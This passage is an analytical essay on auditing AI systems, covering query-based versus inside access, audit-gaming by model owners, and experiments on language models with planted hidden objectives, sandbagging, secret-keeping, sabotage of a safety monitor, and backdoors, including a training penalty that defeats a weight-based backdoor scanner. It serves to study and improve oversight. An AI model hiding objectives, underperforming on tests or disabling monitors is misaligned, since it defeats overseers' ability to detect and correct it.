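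Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a false clue to one class of training images. The clue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, one network that estimated age from hand X-rays learned to associate the tag with children who had not reached puberty.

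They then tried three types of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that mattered most, a concept method measures the influence of features that the user names, and a ranking method lists the training images that most affected an answer. If the researchers already knew about a tag or stripes, the heat maps and the concept method could confirm that the network relied on that clue. Neither worked well for the blur. The heat maps also highlighted clues in networks that did not use them, so they could make a sound network look faulty.

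In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible false clues. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty network:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 |

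Explanations made people more doubtful, but none of the methods led them to reject the faulty network unless they were warned, and then only the concept method did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year (2022), is more optimistic. It compares explanations of faulty and sound networks and argues that some methods may reveal unknown clues. However, an auditor usually has only the suspect model and no sound version to compare it with.

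These results favour white-box access less clearly than one might expect. The methods Adebayo and colleagues tested all use a network's internals, and they mostly failed when the user had no prior suspicion. To check that a network relied on a clue, the researchers added the clue to other images and looked at whether the answers changed, which requires only queries. An auditor most needs a reason to suspect the tag, and outside-the-box access can provide one. Someone who knows that all the children's X-rays came from one hospital will soon think to look for that hospital's marks. The experiments cover only images and the methods available in 2022, so newer ways of reading a model's internals may do better.

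### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the same training data and procedure can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor therefore can't establish how a lender's model behaves from documents about how it was built, and has to test the model itself, which they compare to crash-testing a car.

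Black-box tests also have practical advantages. They expose little of the owner's secret, and an auditor can run them before the system goes into use. Because they work for any kind of model, a regulator can apply one standard test to every lender and reuse it when a lender replaces its model. The tests are also easy to repeat, whereas human recruiters would need a long time to reassess hundreds of applications and could hide their real preferences.

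Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they worked responsibly. One of their examples is Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking objective could have asked about the weighting much earlier.

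Casper and colleagues could agree with nearly all of this, since they argue only that the minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur still disagree with them about how much to add, and think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, because nobody can design a separate audit for every system.

One proposal is to decide who has the burden of proof when an audit is inconclusive. Suppose the law lets the approval rates of two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points, and an auditor who submits 100 applications for each group gets 60 and 50 approvals. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −4 to 24 points, so the true gap may well be below 5, but it may also be 20. An auditor who presumes that the lender complies therefore has to pass it, while one who presumes that it does not has to fail it.

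Whether a model is presumed fair or biased also affects what its owner is willing to disclose. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias with "statistically significant" results, but its rules do not specify which presumption applies. If the auditor has to prove bias, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. An employer that has to prove fairness has a reason to offer more data, and perhaps more access. Requiring proof of fairness is attractive for secret models because an owner can still keep its model closed if it accepts the risk of failing the audit.

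### What an auditor can guarantee from queries

Levy and Perl propose certificates modelled on aviation, where a flight-control system may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. A regulator would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. An auditor would then estimate an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate without looking inside it.

Counting failures alone would take about three billion tests without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl's recommended method needs far fewer tests. It makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these values and uses the curve to estimate how often the confidence would exceed a set limit, even if it never did in the tests. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough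 to check exactly, the estimates were within 1% of the true rates.

The certificate is only as reliable as the bell curve's fit, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the curve does not suit every kind of input. The method also needs the model's confidence values, which count as grey-box access in Casper and colleagues' terms. It covers random faults but not deliberate attacks, so a model with a backdoor could still get a certificate.

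An audit can be much cheaper if the model's owner cooperates. Estimating a failure rate to within about 1 percentage point takes roughly 10,000 tests, which is expensive if experts have to judge every answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe how the owner can do most of this work without the auditor having to trust the owner. In the simplest version, the auditor picks 10,000 inputs, the owner reports the result for each, and the auditor rechecks a small random sample. To shift the failure rate by 1 percentage point, the owner would have to misreport at least 100 results. An auditor who rechecks 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

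Couteau and colleagues assume that nobody changes the model during the process. They also allow for honest disagreement about how to judge an answer, as long as it is small compared with the error the auditor wants to detect.

An owner that recognises the auditor's queries can answer them differently from how it answers its customers' applications. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the audit. They propose that auditors collect their own examples with known correct answers. An owner that alters its answers to look fair will get more of these examples wrong than one that gives its model's real answers. The examples must stay private, because an owner that knows them can always produce answers that look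 both fair and honest.

In experiments, model owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Raising the number of queries to as many as 5,000 eliminated the problem in only one of four cases, where the model had to recognise whether people in photographs were smiling. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so altered answers stand out. Predicting who will repay a loan is much harder, so a dishonest lender could pass off many altered answers as ordinary errors.

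These experiments assume that the owner can identify every audit query and sees them all before answering. Auditors can make their queries harder to identify by disguising them as ordinary applications. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) suggests comparing the owner's answers with a second source that the auditor trusts, even if the two do not match perfectly. Decision letters collected from customers could be such a source.

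The owner might also behave honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) looks for sets of queries that would protect against this, assuming the new model must still give the same answers to the auditor's queries. For the loan rule, a few answers leave the owner almost no room to change the model. But if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, the owner can preserve those answers and still change the model's output on every other input. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that for such models, no way of choosing the queries is better than picking them at random.

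Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access. A published commitment to the weights would also deal with changes after the audit, but it does not help the auditor learn what a flexible model does on inputs nobody has tried.

The models that are easiest to audit with queries are also the easiest to copy. A regulator can check a simple scorecard almost completely from the outside, but the scorecard's owner has little left to keep secret. If an owner convinces a court that copying its model would take many thousands of queries, the court has a good reason to send in an inspector, because auditing the model by queries alone would also be hard.

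## What auditors have found with and without inside access

To test whether auditors find more with inside access than without it, researchers need models with known faults, so they plant a fault and see whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it. Most of these experiments use language models, and their results support inside access less clearly than Casper and colleagues' arguments suggest.

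"White-box access" covers several kinds of access that an owner could grant separately. An inspector may read the model's internal activity as it runs, or retrain the model and see what changes. Inspectors often also see the training data and documents, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access.

### The hidden objective of 2025

Most later experiments build on Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well.

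In this training, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), researchers first gave the model documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason. An auditor who notices chocolate in unlikely recipes still has to find what connects it to the model's other odd behaviours.

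*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. A single game with four teams cannot show which kind of access made the difference, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore used AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times with different tools. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat access, data analysis tools, and interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internal activity. The agent won the game 13% of the time.

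Much of this success depended on the training data. One of the interpretability tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed when the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when it was trained on data without them. The tool may have worked largely as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

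An ordinary search also worked well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the data from the first stage of training, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Adding tools for reading internal activity didn't improve their results. Agents that could also search the data from later stages did worse, because they assumed the fault came from there and spent most of their time on it. A regulator that asks an owner for everything could likewise spend most of its time on the wrong material.

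### Reading internal activity without the data

A real fault may not come from any particular documents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether agents could find the objective without the training data. They used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the activity and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

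‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Leaving something important out of a description makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative as training continues. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. But the formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details. For example, given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions.

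Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool and no training data found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that internal activity can reveal something hard to find from outside. The result is still modest, since the agents failed more than five times out of six. It also depended on where in the model the tool read the activity. A version that read a later stage of the calculation mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Building the tool also required training two copies of the suspect model, so an inspector would need much more than permission to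 watch the model run.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many more faults. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear constantly, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. They also trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

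The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and succeeded if any of them was right.

Three of the output-only tools make the model write something other than an ordinary reply. The agent can give the model plain text to continue, have it write the user's next message, or write the first words of the model's answer. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and collects the results.

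| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output-only | 35.5% |
| Plain text, user's message or first words, used by the agent itself | Output-only | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain text, scaffolded | Output-only | 58.0% |
| User's message, scaffolded | Output-only | 53.2% |
| First words, scaffolded | Output-only | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Output-only | 30.9% |
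| Altering internal activity to make answers more honest | Internal | 22.3% |

None of the five internal tools matched the three best output-only ones. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against admitting faults, the internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The tool meant to make answers more honest did particularly badly, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

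Internal tools helped the agent find some behaviours that it usually missed with chat alone. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the discussion was about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But it discovered the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two scaffolded output-only tools, so this fault did not require inside access either.

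These results do not show that an auditor who can only submit loan applications would do well. An auditor can have the model continue a half-written user message only by controlling the raw text the model receives. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a non-standard form of access. A regulator would have to ask for this access specifically, though an owner could allow it without revealing any weights.

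The best output-only tools may also have recovered the training data indirectly. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned from documents, where it succeeded 83% to 87% of the time. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had it write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

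Some failures came from the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, the agent never used it. In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might get more out of every tool, including those that inspect the model's internals.

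### Secrets and saboteurs

Cywiński and colleagues reached a similar result with models trained to keep a secret. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third adapted its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew it. With the last two models, writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", let an AI auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the models' internal activity helped less. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its internal activity may then contain nothing relevant.

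The gender model resembles a lender's system that secretly treats men and women differently. A real investigator would first have to suspect that gender mattered, but Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model had been trained to know the user's gender. The auditor therefore only had to choose between two answers and would have been right half the time by guessing.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case in which nobody had trained the models to hide. Three of the five models sabotaged work at Anthropic. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them made it stop looking for deception. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly from their behaviour alone.

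The automated summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the software averaged over thousands of them. The researcher solved this by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. More access to the models would not have solved it.

### Retraining the model

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, a team of auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified only one model correctly using queries and readings of internal activity, and two once it could also retrain the models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

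Methods that examined only the models' outputs failed because the underperforming models imitated a model that really was weaker. Readings of internal activity gave better signs of deception, but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, caused false alarms.

Retraining on a single correct example restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues therefore found underperformance easier to remove than to detect. Retraining may be enough for a regulator who needs to know what a model can do, but it won't support an accusation against the owner.

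### Finding backdoors in the weights

Inside access should matter most for backdoors, because an auditor is unlikely to hit the trigger by chance. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method suits a model fine-tuned from a known one. The auditor needs the weights of both, plus about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original.

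The inspector subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the model's vocabulary. Call this measurement *s*(*t*) for token *t*. Ordinary training also changes the weights, and even two clean models give similar rankings of tokens, so the inspector compares each measurement with its average *μ*(*t*) and standard deviation *σ*(*t*) in the clean models:

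*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)) / *σ*(*t*)

The token with the highest *z* is the best candidate. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then quickly try likely completions of the phrase.

Khilar's method found a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A version that decides whether a model has a backdoor raised no false alarms on six clean models, whereas an earlier version had wrongly flagged two. But with only six clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of clearing them all if its true false-alarm rate were 39% (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

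An attacker who knows the inspection method can defeat it. Khilar added the inspector's measurement to the training as a penalty. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. These backdoors were all taught through examples, the kind that Kaneko's theory predicts an inspector can reconstruct.

Khilar cites a scanner that runs the suspect model and looks for text that captures its attention mechanism. It caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Another method, which uses only the weights, separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion. The TrojAI research programme similarly concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

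If backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean models than backdoored ones in routine inspections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lenders' models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about 9 models with backdoors and 50 without. A regulator should treat a flag as a reason to look for the trigger, and act only once somebody has shown that the trigger works.

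### The present reach of interpretability

Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have lowered their ambitions for explaining a whole model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team finds its tools for translating internal activity into text useful, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

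Even with full access to a large language model, a regulator's inspector can't certify that it contains nothing harmful. The inspector can look for particular faults but will miss some.

But Lindsey also gives a reason to expect inside access to become more useful. Newer models can do more of their work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an outside auditor to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working this way than earlier Claude models. The output-only tools that did well in AuditBench were tested on an older model, and they may do worse on newer ones.

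### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults can make a tool look better than it is, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its internal activity. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model on very little besides the secret, which made the internal tools unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A fault that emerges gradually from millions of ordinary records may leave even fainter traces.

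The rules of these games also help the auditor. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an agent with ten guesses never has to conclude that a model has none, and its success rate doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag such a model. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' test were easier to catch because they also damaged some work unrelated to Anthropic.

Other experiments may understate auditors' chances of finding a fault. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, the auditors' opponents designed models to fool them, whereas accidental faults aren't designed to escape detection. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours resembles a lender's model marking people down for their district, so its success rates are a poor guide to how often an audit would find that fault.

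Inside access has helped explain at least one fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' written descriptions of the internal activity suggested that the model was treating users as non-native English speakers because of small, misleading cues. This clue led them to the cause, though they needed the training data to find it. In some training examples, somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

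### Whether any of this explains one person's decision

An audit finding usually describes what a model tends to do. Learning that a lender's model penalises certain districts would help a refused applicant argue her case, but she would still need to know whether the penalty changed her own result. To find out, someone has to run her application again without the penalty.

Reading internal activity while the model processes her application comes closer to an explanation. Written descriptions of this activity can reveal traits the model has inferred about her, such as gender or occupation. Suppose one describes her as probably a recent immigrant, although her application never mentions this. The description could be made up. Even if it is accurate, the model may represent the trait without using it in the decision. Examining the weights raises the same difficulty. When Khilar restored all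 the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found something that accompanies the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it.

A tester can check such a clue by altering the application. In one of the Russian cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian, so that word alone was not responsible. They also intervened inside the model. When a description showed that it was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned it back into internal activity and fed that to the model. This altered the rhyme as intended only about half the time. Editing the text of a loan application is simpler and more direct.

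A trigger recovered from the weights could explain an individual decision very well, though that decision would probably be an approval. If a bank discovers that the phrase "Quartz ledger" gets bad loans approved, it can delete the phrase from a suspicious application and run the application again. If the model now rejects the loan, the bank has a counterfactual explanation for the original approval.

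## Giving inspectors inside access while keeping the secret

An owner can let an inspector test a model's weights without handing over a copy, and the inspector can report a conclusion without publishing the evidence. Casper and colleagues describe technical safeguards (such as a restricted interface to the model), physical safeguards (such as a secure workplace), and legal safeguards borrowed from other audited industries. An owner should decide which of these to accept based on what the inspector needs to find out.

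### An interface to the model

An interface can give an inspector de facto white-box access by running the inspector's programs on the model, within the owner's system, and returning the results. The inspector can then do every kind of test that Casper and colleagues list for the model itself, including calculating gradients, reading and altering internal activity, and retraining. The interface does not give access to the training data or source code, so an inspector would have to ask for those separately. The inspector might well need them, since Anthropic's researchers could explain Claude's unexpected Russian answers only after looking at the training examples.

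The risk of a leak depends on how much data the interface sends back. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. If the interface returned at most one megabyte a day, copying the weights would take at least 14,000 days, or about 38 years. An inspector could still use the results to train an imitation of the model, so a contract should forbid that.

Even a short reply could contain the loan rule's three secret numbers, so its owner needs a tighter limit on replies. For example, the inspector's program could try every postcode on a thousand applications and return only "yes" or "no", depending on whether any postcode changed a score. A "yes" would expose the 1-point penalty without revealing any of the weights.

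The inspector also reveals the tests to the owner, who can prepare for them next time. The inspector has to know that the interface runs the model that makes the real decisions, and a zero-knowledge proof could establish this.

The owner normally pays for the interface and the computing. A large developer probably has most of the tools already, because its own researchers use them. If the access is voluntary, the owner decides which programs to run, and an inspector who is refused can do little except publish the refusal.

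### Work on the owner's premises

Inspectors who work in the owner's offices can also read documents and question staff. Someone at the lender may remember why a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 3 points, a reason nobody could learn from the weights. But the inspectors may remember what they read, so the owner relies on confidentiality agreements and on control over what they publish.

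Two AI companies began arrangements of this kind in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

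The table compares three of these agreements. The terms for METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms for the other two come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

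| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, but no results on internal-only models |
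| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within preset categories, and decides what falls into a category | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

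OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics think the company has fallen well short of that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo Research may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

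Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This is better than leaving these decisions to the staff under inspection, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule them.

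These assessors all study AI safety questions, such as whether a model works against its developers, and none of them will explain to a refused applicant why a language model turned her down. A bank could offer similar terms to an inspector of its scoring model, but the inspector would need a different task and access to the applicant's file.

### An expert appointed by a court

In CK's case, the Vienna court appointed an expert because it could not work out on its own what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not go through the expert's list item by item, but its reasoning suggests the following division:

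| Item on the expert's list | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| CK's data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | CK |
| The value she received for each factor | CK, unless the values would give away the whole formula |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | CK for the intervals she falls into, the court for the rest |
| The mathematical formula | The court, unless it is simple enough to explain the decision and the court finds no good reason for secrecy |
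| Scores from the six months before and after hers | The court |

CK has the strongest claim to the first item, since the controller must let her understand which of her data it used. Her claim to the values is less clear. Under the loan rule, the applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment got 6 points for her income and lost 3 for the missed payment. If she knows that points rise in proportion to income, she can work out two of the lender's three secret numbers. But if the lender gives 6 points to every income from €30,000 to €40,000, she learns only one row of its table. Since people can also ask for the credit profile itself, an agency would find it hard to justify withholding every value behind it.

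She could use her own intervals much like a counterfactual, to see how far a figure would have to change before it counted differently. She would still need to know how many points the next interval adds.

An expert should get both the formula and the other scores, because each can be used to check the other. Suppose a lender gives the expert the original loan rule but uses a version that subtracts 1 point for a certain postcode. The expert picks 200 past applications at random, applies the formula to each and compares the result with the recorded score. If 2% of applicants live in the postcode, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and that person's recorded score will be 1 point lower than the formula gives. Several such cases from the same postcode would make the reason obvious.

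This check requires the other applicants' data as well as their scores, though the expert's list mentions only scores. The Vienna court asked whether the agency should pseudonymise other people's data before disclosing it. Pseudonymising would protect those people poorly, since a date of birth, sex and address can identify someone without a name. Two suitable records would also be enough to calculate both weights in the loan rule. The expert should therefore make the comparison and tell CK the result.

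The EU's trade secrets directive contains rules that a court could copy. A judge can limit documents and hearings to a small group and publish a judgment with the secret passages removed. The duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends, unless the information becomes generally known or a court finds that it was never a trade secret. But the small group must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

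These rules apply to disputes over stolen or misused trade secrets, so they do not directly cover CK. A company accused of stealing Dun & Bradstreet's formula would have the right to send someone to see the evidence, while CK, who only wants to know why she could not get a phone contract, might have to rely on the judge. A court could reduce this imbalance by letting her lawyer or an expert of her choice see the formula under a duty of secrecy. The Court of Justice's ruling leaves room for this because it allows partial disclosure to the other party.

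A judge decides any dispute about what the expert may see, which is a clear advantage over the voluntary agreements. But the process is slow and expensive. CK won her case against the agency in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce the decision in February 2025. The Court of Justice left the parties' costs to the Vienna court and did not discuss who should pay for the expert. Few people would risk having to pay these costs over a contract worth €120 a year.

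### Access by a regulator

Since May 2018, Article 58 of the GDPR has let data protection authorities carry out audits, order a controller to provide information, and obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. They can also enter the controller's premises and examine its equipment, subject to national or EU procedural rules. The article's wording is broad enough to cover source code and model weights when an investigation requires them, though it doesn't mention either.

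A controller that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can challenge the authority's order in court. A person can complain to the authority for free, and the authority must tell her the outcome. For someone like CK, a complaint is a cheaper route than paying for an expert, provided the authority has staff who can examine a model.

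Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the act, full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, through an interface where appropriate. They can demand source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the act's requirements, and only after other tests and checks have proved insufficient. Legislators kept this power even though, as Casper and colleagues report, Google lobbied the EU in 2021 with the claim that there would always be better checks than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

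Article 74 does not mention weights. Elsewhere, the act expressly lets certification bodies examine a trained model's parameters when other checks are not enough, so an owner might argue that legislators left them out of Article 74 on purpose. An authority could reply that it can test the model through an interface and does not need a copy.

For banks, the authority will usually be the national financial supervisor. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask for the documentation under Article 77. If the documentation does not show whether a system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Article 78 obliges everyone involved to protect trade secrets, including source code.

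The requirements for high-risk systems in credit and recruitment apply from December 2027. A system that a lender already uses by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so an old scoring model could go uninspected under the act for years. A formula whose weights employees chose by hand probably does not count as an AI system. The GDPR applies in both cases. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026, including the language models a bank might use to read applications. It can request access through an interface or to source code, and can appoint independent experts.

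People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the AI Act does not entitle them to a finding on their own case. The authority may find that a lender's documentation is in order without running the applicant's file through the model. Someone who wants to know whether the decision about her was correct would therefore do better to complain to the data protection authority.

### Leaks, independence and cost

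Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, and fines or contract penalties cannot make leaked information secret again. The extra risk is small if 20 ordinary letters would already reveal the lender's approval rule, but larger for training data or a valuable language model. Inspectors can also make an owner's secrets safer. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

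An inspector who depends on the company may also become reluctant to criticise it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

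Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The daily work is similar, but Anthropic can send its inspectors away and a bank cannot. This dependence on Anthropic's permission seems a more serious weakness than the social ties, which METR could reduce by choosing different staff. Court experts and regulators do not need the owner's permission to continue, but they could still be too close to the industry, particularly if the few people who understand credit scoring also earn their living advising lenders. A court should at least ask an expert about past clients.

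Small firms would find inspections harder to afford. Suppose a thorough inspection costs €30,000. A credit bureau that scores three million people a year would pay one cent per person. A lender that refuses 300 applicants a year would pay €100 per refusal, and might give up automated scoring or stop lending to people whose applications are hard to assess. Many small lenders buy scores from a bureau, so one inspection of the bureau could serve all of them. A lender with its own simple scorecard needs less inspection, since an auditor can check most of the scorecard with queries. Inside inspections are easiest to justify for widely used models that auditors cannot check adequately with queries.

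### Trusting a finding that nobody can check

METR's first report under its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers may have to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

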